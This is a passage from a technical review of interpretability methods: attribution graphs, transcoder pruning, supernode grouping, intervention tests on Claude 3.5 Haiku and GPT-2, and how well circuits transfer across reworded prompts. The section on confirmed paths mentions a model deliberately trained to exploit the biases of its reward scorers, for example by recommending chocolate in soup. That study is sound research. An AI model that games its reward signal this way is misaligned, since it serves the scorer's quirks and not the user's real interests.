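The transcoder with learned thresholds, the kind Ameisen and colleagues used, has the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. A graph can therefore score better because it has more nodes, even though they also make it harder to read. The differences between the replacement scores are fairly small, and Zhuo and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt.

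These numbers don't establish that graphs for GPT-2 explain more than graphs for Qwen3. Draye and colleagues' transcoders leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, about as much as Zhuo and colleagues' do, but their replacement score is about 0.8 rather than 0.6. Depth may be one reason, since Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Qwen3-8B-Base has 36. The prompts, the number of active features and the way the scores were calculated may also differ. Draye and colleagues tried training transcoders to maximize the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so researchers usually still minimize reconstruction error and hope that the graphs improve too.

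Zhuo and colleagues computed these averages only on prompts that the model answered correctly with a probability below about 82%, where the right token was fairly rare in general text and did not appear in the prompt. The last condition excludes every case in which the model copies its answer from the prompt, including indirect object identification. The averages are better evidence than a few hand-picked graphs because nobody chose the prompts for having a readable mechanism. But they describe next-word prediction on a filtered sample of text, and we have no comparable average for how complete the graphs are for refusals, multi-step reasoning or the other behaviors in the best-known cases.

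### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues' pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, then prunes edges in a similar way. The default settings keep nodes with about 80% of the influence, and edges with about 98% of what remains. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs manageable without losing important paths.

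They show the effect on a made-up acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG".

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The scores in this table treat pruned nodes as errors, so they combine the loss from pruning with the loss from imperfect features. At the default setting, 30% of the input to the remaining nodes, weighted by importance, comes from something the reader can't see. Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by 0.04, while pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, even though it removes fewer nodes. This supports the idea that a small part of the graph has most of the influence, at least for this prompt. But 27 nodes are still more than most people could follow at once, and at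 that size the score is below 0.6.

Pruning ranks nodes one at a time, so it can remove a group of weak nodes that have substantial influence together. Suppose one feature has 40% of the influence and 60 others have 1% each. At the default setting, the algorithm keeps the strong feature and 40 of the weak ones. If the 20 it drops all contribute to the same step, the graph would omit a step with half as much influence as the strongest feature. The computation would then look more concentrated than it is.

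Anyone making a graph with open software has to make similar choices. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that lets users set how much node and edge influence to keep. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. Users can also limit how many nodes the program traces back from, since long prompts otherwise need too much memory. Two people could therefore produce different graphs for the same prompt and model without either making a mistake. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when a large share of the flow starts at error nodes, and pruning can't restore them.

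### From nodes to boxes

A default graph with 55 nodes is still too complicated for a published figure, so researchers group nodes into supernodes. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode because they influence the same later nodes and only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

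Ameisen and colleagues group features by different rules depending on the claim they want to illustrate, although the grouping seems harmless here. Sometimes they group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes those that promote similar tokens, and sometimes those with similar connections. They call the process inherently somewhat subjective and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. They also include features with several unrelated meanings if one meaning fits. For example, the "Michael Jordan" box in one diagram contains a feature that is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

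A box also hides how its members differ. In the acronym diagram, the box for saying a word that starts with D contains six features, while the equivalent box for A contains one. An arrow between two boxes is a weighted average of the edges between their members, so the diagram doesn't show whether a strong arrow represents many moderate connections or one very strong one.

Researchers need supernodes partly because transcoder features are often narrower than the concepts they want to describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found features that were active on some of them, but none that was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the transcoder got larger. Splitting a concept this way spreads its influence over more nodes, so each node is more likely to be pruned before researchers can group them.

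Grouping features into labeled boxes also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism recurs. Two diagrams could each have a box labeled "say 'during'" even if the boxes contain different features. The matching labels would suggest that the model does the same thing on both prompts, but the graphs might not show that. Judging how typical a graph is therefore requires comparing the features inside the boxes as well as the labels.

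Automatic grouping would at least apply the same rule to every graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering nodes by the directions they write to and by their connections in the graph, but found that no automated method could produce all the groupings they needed. Users of the open software still group nodes by hand, holding down the G key and clicking on the nodes they want to merge, according to the library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Draye and colleagues' interface also lets users define their own clusters and intervene on a whole cluster at once.

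The final diagram usually contains only some of the supernodes a researcher could have drawn. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure whether such diagrams are sufficient. A diagram could be scored like a pruned graph, by treating every omitted node as an error, but the score would be hard to interpret because leaving out either "this is a math problem" or a rival route to the answer would lower it. Without any such score, though, the published numbers apply to graphs much larger than the diagrams most people see.

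### Why high scores don't show that the labels are right

The replacement and completeness scores depend only on the strengths of the connections, so swapping the labels "Texas" and "basketball" would change neither score.

A more extreme example shows how little the scores depend on anyone's understanding. Suppose researchers used an MLP block's own neurons as the features and left none out. The neurons would reproduce the block's output exactly, so there would be no error, and both scores would be 1. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, however, so the graph would be perfectly complete and almost unreadable. (When Ameisen and colleagues used neurons as a baseline, they set the weaker activations to zero, because stronger ones are easier to interpret.)

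People label features mainly by reading the texts on which they are most active, which can produce convincing labels for directions with no special meaning. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older Google language model. Annotators looked at sets of sentences that scored highest along various directions in the model's activity. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences chosen at random. Finding a pattern is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. The experiment doesn't show that the labels of transcoder features are wrong, because training selects those features for reproducing the model's activity, so they aren't random directions.

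Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their feature labels on addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had made "numerous mistakes" when labeling features from text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They had mistaken an intermediate step, specific to certain inputs, for a result that several such steps could produce. The sum 7 + 8, for example, also ends in 5 but involves a different feature.

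No similar list of cases exists for concepts such as harm or refusal, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse there. They say that human interpretations of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. Error nodes don't include this kind of error, because a feature can reproduce the model's activity accurately, and so raise both scores, while its label explains only part of what it does.

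Labels based on examples may also fail to predict what a feature does. Shi and colleagues summarize a preliminary test from a May 2026 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features from a cross-layer transcoder. A language model had to predict which feature in each group would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, 0.381 when it also saw the later features each one influences, and 0.355 when it saw the tokens each one promotes as well.

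With only ten groups, the small differences are unreliable, but the texts alone were barely better than guessing. Researchers would also be most likely to merge similar-looking features into a supernode, so a box with a single label may contain features that do different things.

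## Intervention tests of attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so even a complete and correctly labeled graph could be wrong about the original model. Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls a graph a hypothesis that becomes a finding only when someone intervenes on the model. The features come from the transcoder, but the original model produces the output, so the experiment can distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same answer when no features are changed.

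### Changing a feature in the original model

Researchers test a feature's effect on the original model by changing the MLP outputs, because the model has no transcoder features to switch off. They run the model on the prompt and calculate what the feature writes to each layer at its actual activation and what it would write at a different one. They then run the model again with the difference added to the MLP outputs. They usually do this for all the features in a supernode at once.

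The experiment also holds attention patterns at their values from the first run, as the graph does, so it can't detect any effect that a feature has by changing where heads attend.

Features that write to many layers complicate the procedure. If researchers added the change at every layer as the model ran, they might count it twice, because an altered output in layer 2 can alter what the MLP block in layer 3 produces. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance, and hold the outputs at those values. The model's own MLP blocks respond to the change only after the last layer in the range.

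Ameisen and colleagues also describe *iterative patching*, which recalculates the features within the patched range of layers so they also respond to the change. This captures more of a feature's effect, but errors can cascade because the method repeatedly converts activity into features and back. They prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges. The open library by Hanna and colleagues offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default.

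### Agreement that comes "for free"

Constrained patching guarantees some agreement with the graph. Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output, with A in layer 1, B in layer 4 and C in layer 8. A has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to B's input, so A supplies 2 of B's total input of 3. If researchers set A to −4 and patch every layer up to B, A's contribution changes from 2 to −2, B's input falls to −1, and B switches off.

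The change in B was guaranteed, because the researchers held everything else that feeds B at its original value and calculated A's effect on B from the same fixed weights they used to draw the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that this effect comes "for free" and that the real test is whether C and the output change as predicted. The original model's MLP blocks compute everything after the patched range, so C will fall only if those blocks respond to the altered activity as the graph indicates.

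According to Lindsey and colleagues, the later effects can differ from the prediction because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect in the graph doesn't exist in the original model. When a diagram shows a suppressed box next to the one the researchers changed, how to interpret the suppression therefore depends on where the patched range ended. If it ended at the suppressed box, the suppression is only a check on the arithmetic.

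No single range of layers suits every experiment, because a short range leaves out part of what a feature writes and a long one prevents intermediate features from passing the change on. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and later that promote parts of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as they extended the range toward the final layer.

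### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues first tested the Dallas graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those that promote saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but had little effect on the "Texas" features. The outputs also changed in sensible ways. Without the "Dallas" group, Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals, and without the "say a capital" group, it gave completions that weren't capitals.

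They then predicted, more specifically, that if the answer depends on an intermediate step for Texas, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. To test this, they built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found its "California" features. They suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

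Getting "Sacramento" is better evidence than just losing "Austin" would have been. Almost any serious damage to the model could stop it from answering "Austin", but few kinds of damage would make it answer "Sacramento". The "California" features could conceivably promote "Sacramento" without using the rest of the circuit, since they come from a prompt with that answer. The experiment on the "say a capital" group makes this less likely, because it shows that the model also needs features that promote naming a capital.

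The swap doesn't measure how much the two-step route normally contributes compared with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, because a strong enough intervention on one route can override the other. The interventions were sometimes very strong. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject features more strongly when the replacement was not a U.S. state, and they suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit.

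In a version of the swap in Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their original value, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, but its probability was only 30%. "San", probably the start of a name such as San Francisco, had 11%.

### Changing a rhyme at the line break

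Lindsey and colleagues used a poem to test whether features at one position influence a word several tokens later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph shows features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line begins. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

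They also varied the position of the intervention, suppressing the features for both planned words and injecting a feature for "green", found in another poem, at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The features for the planned words are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could be expected to do little. Injecting "green" elsewhere also had no effect, which is more informative because the injection added activity that was not already present.

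The planned word also affects the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues built a separate graph for the word "like" in the second line. In that graph, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit "habit". They then sampled 500 complete lines for each intervention and found that the model restructured the whole line to reach the new ending.

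Lindsey and colleagues also tried the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Random sampling makes this result more useful because the poems weren't picked to suit the method. However, one of the example successes for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so it is unclear how strictly they counted.

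The 70% also measures something different from the estimate that planned words appear in about half of poems. Injecting a feature shows that the model can use it, but not that the model would have planned without the injection. In one of these poems, the first line ends in "light" and the injection led the model to end the second with "verdant green", which doesn't rhyme, so the injected feature overrode the constraint that planning is supposed to help satisfy. Suppressing "rabbit" in the carrot poem is better evidence of ordinary planning, because it removes something that the model had activated by itself.

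### Suppressing digits in 36 + 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has two main routes. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in Haiku by setting each group of features to the negative of its original value.

The two routes were largely separate. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole route for the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the estimate of size but left the last-digit route mostly intact. Together, these results support the graph better than either would alone, because general damage would probably weaken both routes.

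The outputs support a less detailed story than one might hope.

| Suppressed features | Simple prediction | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 |
| First number ends in 6 | 98, because 9 + 9 = 18 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 92, because 6 + 6 = 12 | 91 |

When the 6 is missing, the model confidently answers 98, as though it had kept its estimate of the sum's size and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, it should answer 92 when the 9 is missing, but it answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt. Both results fit the broad claim that one route sets the last digit and another sets the approximate size. But the specific rule that the model doubles the remaining digit predicted only one of the two answers, and someone who had run only the first experiment might well have believed it.

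Other interventions spread the model's answers over a range of numbers instead of replacing one answer with another. One group of features responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, like an entry in a memorized addition table. Suppressing this group spread the answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the later group for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

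Lindsey and colleagues ran a further test on one of these table entries, which also became active when Haiku predicted 1995 as the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Suppressing the entry had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its effect through later features was strong enough to change the answer. Replacing it with the entry for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The experiment tests the longer paths in the graph, because most of the effect passed through later features.

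### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

In a case study, researchers choose which groups of features to change, so the interventions that succeed may not be typical of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested a sample of 20 prompts more systematically, ablating every feature in turn.

The first test measured how much ablating each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities. A feature's total influence on the output, calculated from all its paths through the graph, predicted this change best, followed by the strength of its direct connection and then its activation. The graph's indirect paths therefore contain information about the original model.

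They then took pairs of features and compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one, according to the graph, with how much the later feature changed when they ablated the earlier one. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Its square, about 0.52, is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

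The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't fully test the sign or size of the effect that an edge represents. Influence scores have no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues compared them with the absolute size of each effect. A graph that showed one feature exciting another when the first actually suppressed the second would score just as well. A ranking also doesn't measure how large the effects are, only their order.

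The method may also guarantee some of the correlation. Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching over three layers, starting at the ablated feature's own layer, and describe this choice as arbitrary. If a later feature reads from within those layers, the ablated feature's direct effect on it has to match the graph. The single correlation they report doesn't separate these feature pairs from those where the prediction could have failed.

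*DifFRACT* applies a related test to an image generator, ablating one feature at a time in the original model, and reports a similar level of agreement. This suggests that the result isn't peculiar to one language model. However, *DifFRACT* also relies on correlations and doesn't check whether the effects have the predicted size.

### Disturbing both models in the same way

In their most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues compare the whole local replacement model with the original model. They perturb the activity at one token position in both models, holding attention fixed, and record how activity in later layers changes. If the replacement is mechanistically faithful, the changes in the two models should match.

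Let v be the change in the original model and u the change in the replacement. Two standard measures of how well they match are

cosine similarity = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

normalized error = ‖u − v‖² / ‖v‖²

The cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two changes. It is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are unrelated in a space with thousands of dimensions. The normalized error also depends on the sizes of the changes and is 0 if they match perfectly.

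One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. If u and v have the same length, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement's response could be about the right size but point roughly 37 degrees away from the original's. That is far better than chance, but the error is already noticeable after a single layer.

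The discrepancies then compound over later layers. The direction of the local replacement model's response gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes much of the error in size. The original model rescales its activity at every layer in response to a disturbance, but the local replacement model keeps the scaling factors from the undisturbed run.

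The error terms, which hold the part of each MLP output that the features miss, also stay at their undisturbed values. A disturbance might change that part in the original model, but the replacement can't reproduce that change.

Larger transcoders predicted the direction of the response to an intervention about as well as smaller ones, with signs of a slight decline, and made larger errors in predicting its magnitude. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders also had broadly similar cosine similarities. Yet larger transcoders and cross-layer designs both improve the replacement and graph completeness scores. A researcher who chose a transcoder by those scores could get a more complete graph that predicts interventions no better.

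These results are hard to reconcile with the success of the case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The case studies probably look better partly because they use a less demanding test. A swap succeeds if "Sacramento" becomes the most likely token, even if the model's activity in the middle layers differs considerably from the prediction. The systematic test compares the whole pattern of activity with the prediction. The predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a disturbance but much worse many layers later, so a long chain in a graph is less trustworthy than a short one unless an experiment has tested the long chain directly.

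### Groups, strengths and layers

The case studies also give experimenters a lot of freedom. Experimenters usually change a whole supernode at once, so a successful test supports the group's role without showing that each feature in it contributes. One feature might produce nearly all of the effect, and another might counteract the rest without being noticed.

The strength of the intervention is a more serious issue. To suppress a feature, researchers often set it to a negative multiple of its original value instead of zero. Setting it to zero shows the effect of removing the feature's contribution, but a negative value also pushes the model in the opposite direction, which may put it in a state it rarely or never enters on ordinary text.

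In the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing the activation of the feature group for saying "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect, while setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" in prompts about the word "small", they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation. The output began to change at about four times normal activation, and this threshold was fairly consistent across English, French and Chinese.

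Ameisen and colleagues suspect that experimenters need such strengths to compensate for the parts of the mechanism that the features don't capture. This is plausible, given how much of the model's activity the features miss and how narrow many of them are. But a strong intervention would also be necessary if the path contributed little to the ordinary answer, and the intervention alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

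Researchers also choose which layers to intervene on. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. If three ranges reduced the probability of an answer by 5%, 10% and 40%, the diagram would show the 40%. Searching is reasonable because some ranges block the effect that the researchers want to measure. But the reported effect is the largest of several, so it would be more informative alongside the result of the same search on unrelated features.

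Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups in advance, which prevented them from moving a feature to another group when an experiment went badly. They could still adjust the strength of an intervention and the range of layers it covered after seeing a result.

Their other reply is stronger. They regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are simple to interpret and constrained patching doesn't guarantee those effects. Adjusting an intervention's strength can make a weak effect strong, but it can't easily determine which of many thousands of tokens the model will produce. This is why it is convincing when an intervention makes the model answer "Sacramento" or rewrite a line to end in "habit". A fall in the probability of the original answer is much weaker evidence, because many kinds of interference could cause it.

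### A confirmed path and the rest of the graph

If an intervention changes the output in the specific way predicted, the changed features can influence the answer on that prompt through something like the predicted path, but that path may not be the main one. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers. One supposed bias favored chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup.

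In the graph, features for these biases promote "chocolate" only weakly, and several other paths from ordinary recipe features have a stronger effect. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". From this experiment alone, a reader might have concluded that the bias features were the main cause. But when several paths contribute to a close decision, removing a minor one can reverse it.

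Passing an intervention test also doesn't establish that a graph's features are the right units. In a joint post, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, discuss evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition show separate lookup-table entries instead. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

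Both descriptions could predict that disturbing the last digit of one number changes the last digit of the sum. The experiments on 36 + 59 are therefore stronger evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately than that it uses a literal addition table. Distinguishing the two descriptions would require a disturbance for which they predict different answers.

Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In a case study, researchers change only a few groups of nodes, so they don't test most of the graph individually. Confirming the path from Texas to Austin provides no evidence about an unrelated edge in the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues set a much higher standard for future work, predicting the effect of changing any feature, at any layer, on any other feature.

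## The same task in different wordings

A successful intervention shows that a mechanism operates on one prompt, but a mechanism that explains a task must also operate on other wordings of that prompt. A model may process two sentences differently even when people consider them equivalent. For example, GPT-2 small might use different mechanisms to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary" at the start, although a reader would see the same problem in both.

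In 2022, Wang and colleagues added a sentence repeating "Mary" to their prompts, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name much more often. That experiment tested the model's answers, but researchers have to run the circuit itself on new prompts to learn whether it transfers, that is, whether it stays faithful on prompts unlike those used to find it.

### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao) ran circuits on reworded prompts in 136 comparisons across four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt might state that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and the model has to complete "Box D contains the".

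They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, varying the complexity, syntax or vocabulary. The table lists the main IOI variants and GPT-2 small's accuracy on each.

| Variant | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mary first | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 98.8% |
| John first | Begins "When John and Mary" instead | 99.6% |
| Three people | Names Mary, John and Sam, then ends "John and Mary gave a drink to" | 60.8% |
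| Filler | Adds that Mary was talking on the phone before John gives the drink | 68.4% |
| Passive | Ends "John was given a drink by" | 94.8% |
| Letters | Uses "Person X" and "Person Y", and ends "gave a drink to Person" | 99.8% |

They also tested two larger open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out the tasks that each model did badly. The results for GPT-2 small therefore cover only IOI and sequences, and only Llama has results for addition.

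For each variant, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to estimate how much each connection in the model mattered, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They scored circuits on MIB's scale, where 0 matches the model with everything ablated and 1 matches the full model. They then compared circuits on 200 held-out prompts from each variant. If Cᵢ is the circuit found on variant i, and f(C, Dⱼ) is the faithfulness of a circuit C on the test prompts for variant j, then

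shortfall(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

In Qwen, for example, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. The circuit found on the eighth-box questions scored 0.93 on them, so the first circuit's shortfall is 0.66. A transfer counts as failed if the shortfall exceeds a noise threshold estimated by resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
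|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the pairs transfer both ways. But three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so this figure mostly reflects that task. The pairs also aren't independent, because each model's 28 box-position pairs come from only eight circuits, one for each position, and one poor circuit can cause failures in seven pairs.

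A transfer can also count as failed when the shortfall is very small. On the addition task, no circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, but the scores were so stable that two pairs still counted as transferring in only one direction. A reader could reasonably conclude that one circuit explains several wordings of an addition problem.

### What a failed transfer can show

A circuit may fail on new prompts because the model handles them differently, or because it was a poor circuit to begin with. The second explanation may apply to GPT-2 small. When Rai and colleagues tested each of its seven IOI circuits on the variant it was found on, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.85. The John-first circuit outscored the variant's own circuit on four of the other six variants. On passive sentences, it scored 0.85, while the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.52.

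These circuits came from a method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect. A simpler gradient method did far worse on this task, with most scores near or below zero, so its failed transfers aren't evidence about mechanisms. The researchers also ran a slower search on GPT-2 small that ablates every connection directly. The circuits from this search provide a fairer test because they work well on their own prompts.

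| Circuit found on | Gradient search: Mary-first prompts | Gradient search: John-first prompts | Direct search: Mary-first prompts | Direct search: John-first prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-first prompts | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| John-first prompts | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The Mary-first circuit found by the gradient search is mediocre on all prompts, so its low score on John-first prompts might not mean much. The one found by the direct search scores 0.87 on its own prompts but only 0.54 on John-first prompts, which is much better evidence that the order of the names affects how GPT-2 small does the task. The John-first circuit, however, works on both orders, perhaps because it contains everything needed for Mary-first prompts plus something extra.

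The clearest case of separate mechanisms should be a pair of wordings whose circuits don't transfer in either direction. Three of the seven such pairs compare names with letters in IOI, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits still fail to transfer under the direct search. The circuit for names scores 0.62 on letters and the circuit for letters scores 0.65 on names, compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for the native circuits. GPT-2 small answers both kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so an inability to do the task can't explain the result.

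But the letter prompts change more than the vocabulary, because they end in "Person" instead of "to", and "Person" has already appeared before each candidate answer. A head that copies whatever followed an earlier "Person" could help here but would have no equivalent use in the ordinary sentences. The passive variant also differs from the others, because "Mary" is the giver instead of the indirect object. How well a circuit transfers across a task therefore depends partly on how broadly researchers define the task.

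Of the other four pairs, one is three-person and filler sentences in Llama, and the other three are pairs of box positions that all involve the eighth box. In three of the seven pairs, the smaller shortfall exceeds the noise threshold by about two percentage points or less. The threshold also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, although a new sample of 600 discovery prompts could produce a different circuit.

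The circuits' connections give some idea of how large this effect is. Rai and colleagues split the prompts for a single variant in half and found a circuit from each half. The two circuits had an overlap score of 0.58, which means that circuits of equal size share about 73% of their connections, so more than a quarter differ even when the wording is identical. The seven pairs of circuits that fail on each other's prompts have a median score of 0.45. They still share most of their connections, about 62%, while two random sets would share about 5%.

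### One circuit from two tasks

High faithfulness across a varied set of prompts might seem to show that the model handles them all the same way. It doesn't, because the usual search averages each connection's score over all the prompts before choosing the circuit. Suppose three connections have these scores:

| Connection | Score on addition | Score on entity binding | Average on an even mixture |
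|---|---|---|---|
| Used only for addition | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Used only for entity binding | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Slightly useful for both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A search that keeps two connections will choose the first two. The resulting circuit works on both tasks, although no prompt uses both connections.

Rai and colleagues produced this effect in Llama. They found one circuit on addition prompts, one on entity-binding prompts, and one on an even mixture of the two, keeping the total number of prompts at 600.

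| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither specialized circuit explains the other task, and the addition circuit is worse at entity binding than a fully ablated model. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialized for it, because it consists almost entirely of connections from the two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both specialized circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search did not find a more general mechanism that covers both tasks.

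The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tried with this search method. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences scored 0.63 on each task, although a circuit found on repeated sequences alone scored −0.47 on IOI. Uneven mixtures also worked. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone.

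A circuit found on a mixture of tasks doesn't always merge their mechanisms. With the simpler gradient method, the mixture of addition and entity binding gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect captured only one task. The size of the circuit probably matters too. Llama has roughly a million connections at this level of detail, so a circuit limited to 5% of them can include about 50,000. Under a tighter limit, circuits would more often have to leave out one of the mechanisms.

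Averaging can also hide a rare mechanism. If the model uses the example's addition connection on only one prompt in ten, the connection's average falls from 5 to 1, and the search may drop it. The circuit could then score well overall but fail on those prompts.

To avoid merging, Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts by which connections matter on each one, then finding a circuit for each cluster. This separated different tasks perfectly. Within a task, it put the two variants into different clusters for all seven pairs that transfer in neither direction. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of those seven pairs, compared with two when the prompts were divided at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random division. The researchers also had to specify the number of clusters within a task, so the method can't yet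 determine how many mechanisms a task involves.

### Circuits for single prompts

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. They used ACC++, which follows the signals that direct each head's attention, on IOI sentences with both orders of names and 15 wordings. They included only sentences that the model answered correctly. They then measured how many signals each pair of circuits shared and clustered the circuits by similarity.

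In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each order of the names, and wording made no clear difference within a cluster. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters based on wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Which variations in the prompt change the circuit therefore depends on the model, and a person couldn't have predicted them from the sentences alone.

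This agrees with the transfer results for GPT-2 small. Both studies found a difference between the two name orders, though one used connections averaged over hundreds of prompts and the other traced signals through one prompt at a time.

Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each cluster and compared the signals that reach each head. Many were similar, but those reaching one of the Name Mover Heads, 9.9, were very different. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first in the pair, head 9.9 instead relies on signals with vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in parallel structures that mirror an earlier element.

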